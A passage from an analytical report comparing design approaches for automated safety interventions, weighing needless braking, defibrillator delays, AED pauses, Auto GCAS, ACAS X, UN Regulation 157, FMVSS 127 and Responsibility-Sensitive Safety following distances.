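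The three versions of Detroit Assurance that investigators examined failed at similar rates, while a rival braking system, Wabco OnGuard, drew far fewer claims on the same truck models and model years. Needless braking therefore depends partly on design, and a manufacturer may be able to reduce it without adding a pause. However, the comparison covers only needless braking, because NHTSA did not report how often each system braked when it should have. A system can also avoid false alarms by responding to fewer possible hazards.

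Claims Journal (2019) reported that more than 840 Nissan Rogue drivers had made similar complaints, and that NHTSA knew of 14 crashes and five injuries. Nissan had already offered owners a free software update, and NHTSA set out to examine whether this was enough. When NHTSA extended another investigation to Honda CR-V and Accord cars from model years 2020 to 2022, it had counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might relate to the fault. At least 46 of those injury incidents must have happened without a reported crash, presumably because the braking itself threw people forward. In its investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport, NHTSA had 475 reports but only three alleged crashes.

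Such inquiries can take years. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints for an evaluation of unexpected braking that the agency opened in February 2022 and closed in June 2026.

Most of these figures come from complaints, and a driver who sees an empty road may have missed something that the sensors detected. The evidence of a fault is stronger in Hyundai's case. According to NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the company's technical teams reproduced the fault, and dealers will correct it by updating the front camera's software.

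Complaints also cover only one side of the trade-off, because drivers may report a car that brakes for nothing but have no reason to report one that brakes for a child. The investigations are good evidence that needless braking hurts people, but they cannot establish whether it hurts more people than the same braking systems protect.

Uber's 37 earlier crashes and incidents included 25 rear-end strikes by other vehicles and eight sideswipes. The test car was the striking vehicle in only two: in one it hit a bent bollard, and in the other an operator who had taken control to avoid an oncoming vehicle steered into a parked car. A car that often braked for no reason would be hit from behind, but so would one that stopped correctly for red lights in front of inattentive drivers. The NTSB does not attribute the 25 rear-end strikes to needless braking, so they cannot count as evidence for Uber's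 pause.

Needless action by aircraft software has killed far more people. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after the flight-control software acted on a false reading from a single sensor, which indicated that the nose was dangerously high. The software pushed the nose down and, as Jalaeian and colleagues describe, kept doing so despite the pilots' persistent efforts to regain control.

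The 737 MAX case strongly supports confirming an alarm before acting on it, but gives little support for waiting. The false sensor readings persisted, so a filter that only checked whether a reading lasted would have accepted them. Comparing them with the aircraft's other sensor would have exposed the error almost immediately. When independent evidence is already available, designers can build in confirmation without adding a meaningful delay.

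### Why waiting helps with implanted defibrillators

Doctors have tested waiting by giving similar patients devices with different delays, which road-safety engineers can rarely do. An implanted cardioverter-defibrillator monitors the heart for dangerously fast rhythms that start in the lower chambers, and treats them with a burst of rapid pacing pulses or an electric shock. Most of its false alarms come from fast rhythms that start in the upper chambers, which are usually less dangerous. Cardiologists call treatment for these "inappropriate therapy", which is a needless action in the sense used here.

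In the MADIT-RIT trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three ways of programming the device. None had previously had the kind of dangerous rhythm it treats. The table lists the programmed delays and results from the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012).

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
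|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Delay at 170–199 beats per minute | 2.5 s | No treatment, monitoring only | 60 s |
| Delay at 200–249 beats per minute | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| Delay at 250 beats per minute or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Had inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Had appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Fainted | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

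With conventional programming, almost as many patients received inappropriate therapy as appropriate therapy. The other two settings each cut inappropriate therapy by at least three-quarters, and patients did not faint more often.

Far fewer patients in the high-rate and delayed groups received appropriate therapy, meaning treatment for a real arrhythmia, even though real arrhythmias presumably occurred about equally often in all three groups. Patients in those two groups did not faint or die more often, so many of the untreated arrhythmias probably ended by themselves or did little harm. Waiting can therefore prevent unnecessary responses to real hazards as well as to false alarms.

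The results on deaths need more caution. The percentages correspond to about 34 deaths in the conventional group, 16 in the high-rate group and 21 in the delayed group, over an average of 1.4 years. Patients in the high-rate group died at 0.45 times the conventional rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.85. For the delayed group the ratio was 0.56, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.02, which just includes no benefit. The high-rate devices ignored the slower rhythms and waited no longer than 2.5 seconds before treating the faster ones, so the trial gives stronger evidence that a higher threshold reduces deaths than that a long wait does.

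It is also unclear why fewer patients died. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes the trial's main benefit as a large fall in inappropriate shocks. But the share of patients who had one fell only from 4% to 2% and 3%, which could be due to chance. The large fall was in inappropriate pacing, from 17% to 2% and 3%. The American College of Cardiology therefore raises the possibility that pacing itself does harm, and calls the results hypothesis-generating. However, *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* cites a pooled analysis of 2,135 patients in which arrhythmias treated with shocks were associated with 20% higher mortality, while those treated with pacing had no similar association.

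Other trials also support waiting. In ADVANCE III, doctors compared two persistence filters. The standard one required 18 of the last 24 intervals between heartbeats to be fast, and the longer one 30 of 40. At 200 beats per minute, 18 intervals take at least 5.4 seconds and 30 take at least 9. Patients with the longer filter had fewer inappropriate shocks and did not faint more often. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* reports that three randomised trials found longer detection reduces unnecessary therapy without compromising safety, and that meta-analyses of them found lower mortality. But it also mentions case reports of patients whose slow arrhythmias went undiagnosed and led to heart failure, respiratory failure or acute liver failure.

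### Why pauses harm patients in cardiac arrest

An automated external defibrillator is a portable device for treating someone who has already collapsed. A rescuer compresses the patient's chest to keep some blood flowing, and the device determines whether the heart has a rhythm that a shock can correct. *Rethinking the 2-minute rule in adult basic life support cardiopulmonary resuscitation* explains that chest compressions distort the electrical signal. The rescuer therefore has to stop while the device analyses it. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* reports that current devices need 8 to 20 seconds without compressions for this analysis.

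*Perishock pause* (2011) relates the length of pauses in chest compressions to survival in 815 patients who had a shockable rhythm outside hospital. When rescuers stopped compressions for 20 seconds or more before the shock, the patient's odds of leaving hospital alive were 0.47 times the odds after a pause of less than 10 seconds (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.82). For pauses of up to 40 seconds, survival fell by 18% with every additional 5 seconds, or by about a third with every additional 10 (0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.67). The length of the pause after the shock made no significant difference.

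Later data also link shorter pauses to better survival, though the difference is smaller. Among 2,006 patients who had a cardiac arrest between 2007 and 2009, the median pause before a shock was 15 seconds. The odds of survival were 1.52 times as high with a pause under 10 seconds as with one of 20 seconds or more.

These pauses were not assigned at random. Crews that pause for longer may be less skilled in other ways or have more difficult patients, and statistical adjustment only partly corrects for this. Still, there is a plausible mechanism by which pauses could cause harm. *Development of the probability of return of spontaneous circulation* used the heart's electrical signal to estimate the chance of restoring circulation, and found that this chance fell steadily while compressions were stopped. It did not drop sharply in the first five seconds, so the paper describes a pause of a couple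 of seconds as potentially acceptable.

The two kinds of defibrillator have opposite results for several reasons, including the base rate of emergencies. The implanted device monitors someone who is usually well, so many of its alarms are false or concern something that will pass. A rescuer fetches the external device because the patient has already collapsed, so the emergency is clear and the only open question is whether a shock is the right treatment.

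Patients also differ in how well they tolerate the wait. Someone whose heart beats 180 times a minute often still has an adequate blood supply and may recover without treatment. The delayed setting in MADIT-RIT therefore allowed 60 seconds before treatment at the slower rates, but only 2.5 seconds at the fastest. In cardiac arrest the heart pumps almost no blood, and the patient deteriorates with every second.

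The external device's check also interrupts a treatment, because the rescuer stops compressions while it analyses the rhythm. When an implanted defibrillator waits, the patient loses only the possible benefit of earlier therapy. The figures in *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* allow a rough comparison. Each minute of delay before the shock lowers the chance of survival by 10–12% without compressions, but by only 3–4% if they continue, so most of the harm comes from the pause in compressions rather than the late shock.

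That gives engineers a way to keep the check and avoid most of the pause in compressions. One algorithm, described in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, analyses the rhythm for 16 seconds while the rescuer continues compressions. The rescuer stops for a 5-second confirmation only if this analysis indicates a shockable rhythm. Otherwise, compressions continue until the end of the two-minute cycle.

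Part of the harmful pause around a shock does not help confirm the rhythm. *Quality of basic life support* reports tests in which the total pause varied almost fourfold between public defibrillators, partly because some do not allow compressions while they charge. When rescuers followed the voice prompts strictly, none of the devices met the international recommendation of less than five seconds.

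Deciding how often to check involves a similar compromise, because frequent pauses deprive the patient of blood flow, but a long gap between them delays a shock that could help. Under the 1998 procedure, rescuers checked often if the rhythm was shockable and less often if it was not. A fixed interval later replaced this schedule because it was easier to follow, and *Rethinking the 2-minute rule in adult basic life support cardiopulmonary resuscitation* notes that rescuers became more efficient as a result.

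### The case for leaving the decision to a person

Advocates of deferral argue that the evidence a machine can collect, which all the checks described so far rely on, is often not enough, because a person may know something no sensor registers. Jalaeian and colleagues point out that a marathon runner can have a resting heart rate below the alarm threshold in many hospitals, so the alarm sounds constantly. The sensor is accurate and the reading persists, so neither a better sensor nor a longer wait would help. A nurse who knows the patient runs marathons can dismiss the alarm at once. Jalaeian and colleagues also argue that automation cannot reliably recognise when its model of the world is wrong, and that somebody outside the system has to notice.

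In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for agents that use large language models to carry out written instructions. These instructions are usually incomplete. An agent that can ask for clarification does not have to guess, and the person can supply the missing context and expertise.

Sometimes the person affected by a decision has the best information for making it. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes that patients with an implanted defibrillator could use a phone app to confirm whether they need treatment. The device relies mainly on heart rate, but some patients have few or no symptoms during a fast rhythm, and they know how they feel. The paper also acknowledges that a long delay can cause a patient to lose consciousness. An unconscious patient cannot answer, so the device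 would have to treat silence as a reason to act. Any system that asks a person for confirmation needs a rule for what to do when no answer comes.

A second argument concerns authority. A patient may reasonably claim the right to refuse a shock, even if the device's judgment is better. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that because people answer for what an automated system does, even while it is in control, they "must be able to take full control" of it. They cite the 737 MAX as an example of what happens when people cannot take control. They also want designers to use forceful interventions sparingly, because a mistaken one can badly impair the person's own performance.

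This argues more strongly for an override than for a pause. The 737 MAX pilots needed the software to stop when they opposed it, not to ask permission first. A machine can preserve a person's authority by acting at once and yielding as soon as the person objects, as the ground-collision system on US fighter aircraft does. Asking first is necessary mainly when nobody can undo the action, as with a shock, or when the action is over before anyone can object.

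Advocates also argue that deferral makes responsibility clearer. Zou and colleagues observe that fully autonomous agents are not formally accountable under existing law, which makes it hard to decide whether the developer, the company using the system or someone else should answer for a mistake. If a person supervises the system, that person can often be held responsible.

Making a person clearly responsible for a system can still be unfair. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that people with too many other tasks will take the blame for automated actions they could not have controlled. They conclude that people need the ability and the time to monitor the system and intervene. The prosecution of the operator in Tempe is only a partial example, because she could have seen the pedestrian without an alert if she had been watching the road. But Uber had made her responsible for emergencies without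 giving her much help in handling them.

Jalaeian and colleagues based their advice on a review of 120 articles and two rounds of feedback, the first from 8 practitioners and the second from 13. Jalaeian and colleagues also call for practical tests of whether the advice improves results. For now, it is informed professional judgment, and it does not establish how much delay a particular system can tolerate.

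Zou and colleagues address the problem of delay directly. They treat human involvement as a balance and express the usefulness of a system as

U = V·S − C_h − C_e,

where V is the value of a successful task, S the success rate, C_h the cost of the people involved and C_e the cost of errors. Designers should choose the amount of human involvement that makes U as large as possible. The objection that people slow the system down "is valid for certain time-critical applications", they write, but for many complex cognitive tasks, a slight delay is acceptable if it significantly improves the success rate. They advise letting the system do most of the work and involving people only at critical decision points. They also expect the best amount of human involvement to shrink as AI improves, so theirs is an argument about present systems and not a permanent claim about machines.

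Their reply is reasonable, but only if the success rate includes cases in which the answer comes too late. Suppose a machine decides correctly in 95% of cases alone and in 99% with a person's help. If the opportunity to act expires during consultation in 6% of cases, the success rate with help falls to 0.99 × 0.94, or about 93%, which is worse than acting alone. With these numbers, consultation improves the success rate only if fewer than about 4% of opportunities expire.

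A software agent about to delete a file loses almost no options by waiting for a person, because the file will still be there in ten minutes. A car with a pedestrian 22 metres ahead has about a second, and whether a person can respond in that time matters more than how good their judgment is. The advice to involve people at critical decision points is hardest to follow in such cases, because the critical decision is also the one with the least time.

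## The case for automatic action at the last moment

Human judgment helps only while there is time to use it, so some engineers leave a person in control for as long as that person could still prevent the harm. After that, the machine acts without human approval.

A machine built this way also waits, but it calculates how long it can safely do so, whereas Uber's system paused for a fixed one second. The machine responds when the calculated time runs out, or immediately if it detects the hazard late.

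### How an F-16 avoids the ground

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. It prevents crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot has passed out, become disoriented or fixated on another task. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Older systems reduced accidents but only warned the pilot, who still had to respond.

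*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a case from May 2016 in which no warning could have worked. A student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9g (nine times the force of gravity). The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Recorded warnings sounded in the cockpit, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student three times by radio to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average rate, it would have hit the ground in about three more seconds.

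The system repeats the same calculation throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, based on its position, speed, attitude and handling.
2. It compares that path with ground heights from a stored map. FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Details*, which describes a design of this kind, takes the highest ground within a circle around each predicted point. The less certain the position, the wider the circle.
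3. It adds a buffer to the ground height to cover errors in the aircraft's measured position, the predicted path and the map, as well as the height lost while the computer works.
4. If the recovery path clears the ground and the buffer, it leaves the pilot in control.
5. When the path would no longer clear them, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

The system tests the recovery path instead of the current path, so it need not intervene in a steep dive while the aircraft can still pull out. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that the system manoeuvres only after a human pilot would have.

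A simplified example shows where that extra time comes from. An aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s, so it loses 100 metres of height each second. Suppose it needs one second to roll level and then pulls up at n times the force of gravity without changing speed. It follows an arc with a radius of roughly v²/((n − 1)g), and the height lost in the pull-up is

v²(1 − cos 30°) / ((n − 1)g).

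The pull-up takes 273 metres at 3g and 137 metres at 5g. The roll takes another 100 metres, so a pilot who intends to pull 3g must start about 373 metres above the ground, while the automatic system, which pulls 5g, can wait until about 237. The aircraft falls from one height to the other in 1.4 seconds. During that time, the pilot's 3g recovery would come too late, but the automatic one would still work.

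The buffer has to fit into those 1.4 seconds. Every 50 metres of buffer brings the automatic recovery forward by half a second, and 137 metres would use up the whole interval. The system would then begin to interrupt pilots who were about to recover on their own. Last-moment action therefore depends on accurate measurements, because any uncertainty makes the system act earlier.

*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) expresses lateness as a mathematical condition that at least one of the aircraft's controls must reach its limit before the point of closest approach. If the aircraft can escape without any control reaching its limit, the system could have waited longer.

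### Why avoiding a collision comes last

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its main requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* explains "do no harm" as a requirement that the system not make safety worse.

Preventing collisions ranks last among the system's priorities because fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose. A system that took control during normal attacks would disrupt their work and lose their trust. Pilots can also switch the system off, and it cannot protect them while it is off. The rule against impeding the pilot therefore helps to prevent collisions over the life of the aircraft, even if it delays some recoveries.

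The order also determines what to do when the system's data are in doubt. If the computer may have the aircraft's position wrong, an automatic pull-up could endanger a pilot who is flying safely, so "do no harm" favours leaving the pilot unprotected for a while. The designers accept that the system will sometimes fail to act when it should, because a trained pilot is normally awake and flying the aircraft.

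### The record so far

Tal Galaor, who runs Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, credited Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the latest count, and announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2 December 2026). That count already exceeds an earlier projection of nine pilots and 11 aircraft saved over the remaining life of the F-16.

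The count comes from the manufacturer, but the individual cases can be strong evidence. An aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without the system. The count leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent and the times it pulled up needlessly. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 crashes.

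Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter organisation, reports that the automatic recovery system performed 1,670 pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of real use, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit of about 3/1,670, or one in 560, for the true failure rate, with 95% confidence. Real emergencies are less orderly than test flights, so the operational rate could be higher.

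The US Navy also plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### How ACAS X decides when to alert

Unlike the ground, another aircraft moves, and its pilot may turn, climb or level off at any moment. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It is a last resort for when airspace design and air traffic control have failed to keep aircraft apart.

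According to slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), TCAS alerts when the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below set thresholds. It then selects a climb or descent, whichever gives the larger miss distance, and the gentlest rate that should achieve the required separation.

Fixed thresholds also trigger alerts for aircraft that would have passed safely. In *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers* (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2025), the laboratory's James Kuchar describes TCAS as safe but prone to false alarms when aircraft fly close together, which they do more often now than when engineers designed it in the 1980s. The problem is worst on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) reports that TCAS alerts so frequently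 there that pilots often suppress its instructions to climb or descend.

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the FAA began to develop in 2009, replaces the fixed thresholds with a comparison of costs. Engineers assign a large cost to a collision and much smaller ones to an alert or a change of instruction. For each situation s, a computer then finds the action a with the lowest expected total cost:

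J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)].

Here c is the immediate cost of the action, P is the probability that it leads to situation s′ a moment later, and J(s′) is the lowest expected cost from there onwards. Waiting is one of the actions. The computer starts at the closest approach and works backwards, so when it evaluates waiting, it has already calculated how well the system could do with the time that would remain. Engineers run this calculation in advance and store the results in a table for the aircraft to use during the flight.

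Suppose a collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01. Thirty seconds before closest approach, an immediate alert would leave a collision risk of 0.0001, for a total cost of 0.0101. If the system waits, there is a 10% chance that it will have to alert later and a collision risk of 0.0002. The cost of waiting is

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.0002 = 0.0012,

so it waits. Fifteen seconds later, the other aircraft is still on a threatening course. An alert now costs 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. Waiting brings a 60% chance of a later alert and a collision risk of 0.01, which adds up to 0.016, so the system alerts.

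These numbers are invented, but they show how much the system's decision depends on the cost assigned to an alert. If engineers raised that cost to 0.05, the total cost would be 0.051 for alerting immediately and 0.04 for waiting, so the system would wait longer in the same situation. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how developers tune ACAS X to be acceptable in operation as well as safe.

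Developers have tested ACAS X mainly in simulation. *ACAS X*, from MGHPCC, a computing centre in Massachusetts, reports that over billions of simulated flight hours the system produced far fewer nuisance alerts and improved safety. It was also safer than TCAS in simulations of a worst case where an unmanned aircraft climbed or descended towards an airliner's path in the final seconds. ACAS X can both reduce nuisance alerts and improve safety because it better distinguishes encounters that are likely to resolve themselves from those that are not.

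Simulated results depend on how realistically the simulation models pilots and encounters. On airliners, ACAS X advises the pilot and does not fly the aircraft, so its alert must come early enough for the pilot to respond. The assumptions used for TCAS typically allow about five seconds for this. ACAS X is a last-moment system only in that it alerts the pilot as late as human response time allows.

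### Emergency manoeuvres under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane while the driver's attention is elsewhere. Such a system normally prompts the driver to take over and allows at least ten seconds for a response. When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to act without waiting for the driver.

The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as the risk of a collision that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². When this risk arises, the car must make an emergency manoeuvre, braking up to its full capacity if necessary. It may also swerve, but only within its lane. It must continue the manoeuvre until the risk has passed or the driver switches the system off.

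Uber's system began its pause when it crossed a similar braking threshold, but the regulation requires the car to respond at once. Under the regulation, one purpose of the manoeuvre is to make a crash less severe, so a car may not withhold braking merely because it can no longer avoid the impact.

One of the regulation's performance requirements leaves almost no room for delay. If a slower vehicle cuts in after visibly moving sideways, the system must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision, measured once the vehicle is 30 centimetres into the lane, is longer than

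v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. For a difference of 10 m/s, this comes to 1.18 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² uses 0.83 of them, which leaves 0.35 seconds for everything else. A system with a one-second pause would fail.

### What FMVSS 127 requires

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, covers new cars and other light vehicles with a human driver. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended the original rule of May 2024. The system must warn the driver and brake automatically at speeds of up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian. In tests at up to 62 mph, the car must not touch the vehicle in front, although in the tests above 50 mph the driver is already braking, but too gently. The system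 must also detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver to them.

The standard includes two tests for needless braking, both at 50 mph. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The automatic system must add less than 0.25g of braking in each. The parked-car test addresses the problem that caused most of the false alarms in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*. But a system could pass both tests and still brake for an overhead sign, and two staged scenes cannot show how often a car will brake needlessly over thousands of hours on real roads.

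Carmakers object mainly to the no-contact requirement. Shepardson (2025), in *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates*, reports that they consider it unrealistic at speeds of up to 62 mph. A rough calculation shows why it is difficult. A car travelling at v m/s that brakes at 9 m/s² must start braking v/(2 × 9) seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle, which is about 1.5 seconds at 62 mph. A driver who swerves two metres to the side at 7 m/s² needs √(2 × 2/7), or about 0.76 seconds, at any speed. At 62 mph, the car must therefore start braking while the driver still has time to swerve.

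| Speed | Latest start for braking, before impact | Latest start for swerving, before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 0.75 s | 0.76 s |
| 50 mph | 1.24 s | 0.76 s |
| 62 mph | 1.54 s | 0.76 s |

In a diving F-16, automatic recovery still works after it is too late for the pilot's usual recovery. In a car at 50 mph, however, the automatic brake can prevent contact only if it starts almost half a second before a skilled driver loses the chance to swerve. It will therefore sometimes brake for drivers who were about to steer around the obstacle. Waiting until the driver can no longer swerve would only make the crash less severe. Early braking can still be the better choice, because many drivers would not manage the swerve and the next lane may be occupied. But FMVSS 127 requires more than a strict last-moment rule would.

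The standard remains law, but carmakers do not yet have to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Petition for Review* (2025) challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the case had been on hold since February 2025. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the proposal.

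NHTSA based the proposal partly on preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. It also asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which considers the delay unnecessary and hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up deployment of self-driving cars that also rely on automatic braking.

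### Whether the machine can know when time is up

A machine that acts at the last moment has to detect the hazard beforehand and calculate when that moment will come. Both are comparatively easy when the hazard is terrain. Mountains don't move, so engineers can map them in advance, and Auto GCAS uses no machine learning to recognise them. The system mainly needs to measure the aircraft's own position and motion. It would not detect an obstacle missing from the map, such as a new mast.

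Hazards in a city move, and maps don't show them. The software in Tempe recognised the emergency only shortly before the last moment for braking, and a rule for acting at that moment could not have made up for the late recognition. Detection is easier on motorways, and UN Regulation 157 allows lane-keeping systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic.

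The last moment also depends on how well the vehicle can respond. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 mph and its system, assuming it can brake at 9 m/s², starts braking 1.24 seconds before the car would hit an obstacle at its current speed. If the road is wet and the car manages only 5 m/s², it will still be doing about 33 mph when it hits the obstacle. To stop in time, it would have had to start braking about a second earlier. Engineers know an F-16's handling well and can cover the remaining error with a buffer, but a car's grip can change from one street to the next. A buffer large enough for the worst surface would make the car brake early on every dry road.

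### Whether the recovery is safe

For an aircraft close to the ground, climbing is nearly always safe. The sky above a diving fighter is usually empty, and a 5g pull is well within what the aircraft and pilot can take. Even a needless recovery mostly just interrupts the pilot's manoeuvre. The 737 MAX software had no such margin for error, because it responded by pushing the nose down.

When two aircraft are on a collision course, their avoidance systems also exchange messages so that one climbs while the other descends. City traffic has no such coordination to protect the driver behind a braking car or the cyclist beside a swerving one. In most of Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, late braking let the pedestrian walk clear, but that depended on her continuing to walk.

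A gentler intervention can reduce the harm from a needless one. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, criticise systems that take all control from the pilot at once. Their own system, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre. In simplified form,

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup.

The value of λ is 0 while the aircraft is well within its limits and rises towards 1 as it nears a point from which the backup manoeuvre could no longer keep it safe. In tests of this method, a modified F-16 flew 14 scenarios over five flights and stayed within its limits every time, even when the pilot tried to break them. The limits included a minimum and maximum altitude and a boundary the aircraft must not cross. The system knew all of these limits in advance, so the tests support the method of sharing control but provide little evidence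 about hazards that a vehicle has to discover for itself.

### Whether a person can override it

An alert pilot can interrupt Auto GCAS if it activates falsely. If the pilot is unconscious, the recovery continues.

An override also lets a person cancel a correct response by mistake. A disoriented pilot may feel sure that the aircraft is level when it is diving, and a startled driver may steer into the hazard. UN Regulation 157 allows the car to reduce or suppress driver input that would create an imminent risk of collision. Guardrails goes further and enforces its limits against the pilot. Both protect people from their own errors, but they make a false detection more dangerous because the person has less power to correct it.

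Drivers also have less time than pilots to override a mistaken intervention. A pilot can cancel a mistaken pull-up while the aircraft is still climbing safely, but a car braking hard from 30 mph stops in about a second and a half. By the time the driver has realised that the road is clear and pressed the accelerator, the car may already have stopped with a lorry behind it. A driverless car may have no one on board with access to controls, so its designers have to prevent needless braking in advance.

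## The case for slowing down before the emergency

A car that has to choose between waiting and braking hard has already used up most of its time to respond. Supporters of slowing down early want designers to focus on the seconds before that choice. If the car travels slowly enough, or far enough from possible hazards, there is more time to resolve uncertainty before it has to brake hard.

The example of the van and the overhead sign shows how much a car can gain by slowing down early. At 20 m/s, the car that detected the van at 50 metres and paused for one second hit it at 38 km/h. At 15 m/s, the same car needs only 14 metres to brake to a stop, so its time budget is 2.4 seconds instead of 1.25. Sensing, deciding and brake build-up take 0.6 seconds of that, which leaves enough time for an extra second of checking.

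The car can also slow down while it checks. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s again, but brakes at 3 m/s² during the extra second. It has slowed to 17 m/s when full braking begins, and it stops 1.4 metres short of the van. If the object turns out to be a sign, the car has slowed by only 11 km/h.

This caution makes every trip slower, because the car slows for harmless objects as well as dangerous ones. Uber also accepted slower trips when it resumed testing at no more than 25 mph.

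### A following distance that allows for delay

Three researchers at the company Mobileye tried to define how much room a careful driver should leave. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call their rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules express in mathematics the legal duty to take reasonable care. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

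d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The terms are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b, the least braking it must apply afterwards
- B, the hardest braking it expects from the front car

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes at B while the rear car is still accelerating. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s². The table compares two response times.

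| Part of the gap | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the original speed while responding | 10.0 m | 30.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.3 m | 2.3 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 36.8 m | 44.1 m |
| Less the front car's braking distance | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Required gap | 22.0 m | 51.3 m |

One more second of response time adds 29 metres to the gap. At a constant speed it would add 20 metres, but the formula allows for the car speeding up during the delay and then braking from a higher speed. If designers prevent the car from accelerating while it is uncertain, the gap for a 1.5-second response falls to 38 metres.

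A designer who wants a one-second check can therefore include that second in ρ so that the car leaves the extra space in advance. Uber did not allow for its pause in this way.

When the gap becomes too short, RSS allows the car ρ seconds to respond, after which the car must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule will never hit the car ahead, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms with a computer-checked proof that no collisions occur.

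The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than B. A higher B covers harder braking but requires a longer gap. If B were unlimited, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as though it were standing still, and the 22-metre gap would grow to 47 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject an unlimited B because it would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set reasonable values.

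### Inevitable collision states

A vehicle is in an inevitable collision state when it will hit something whatever it does next. *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. Neither braking nor steering can prevent a crash at that point.

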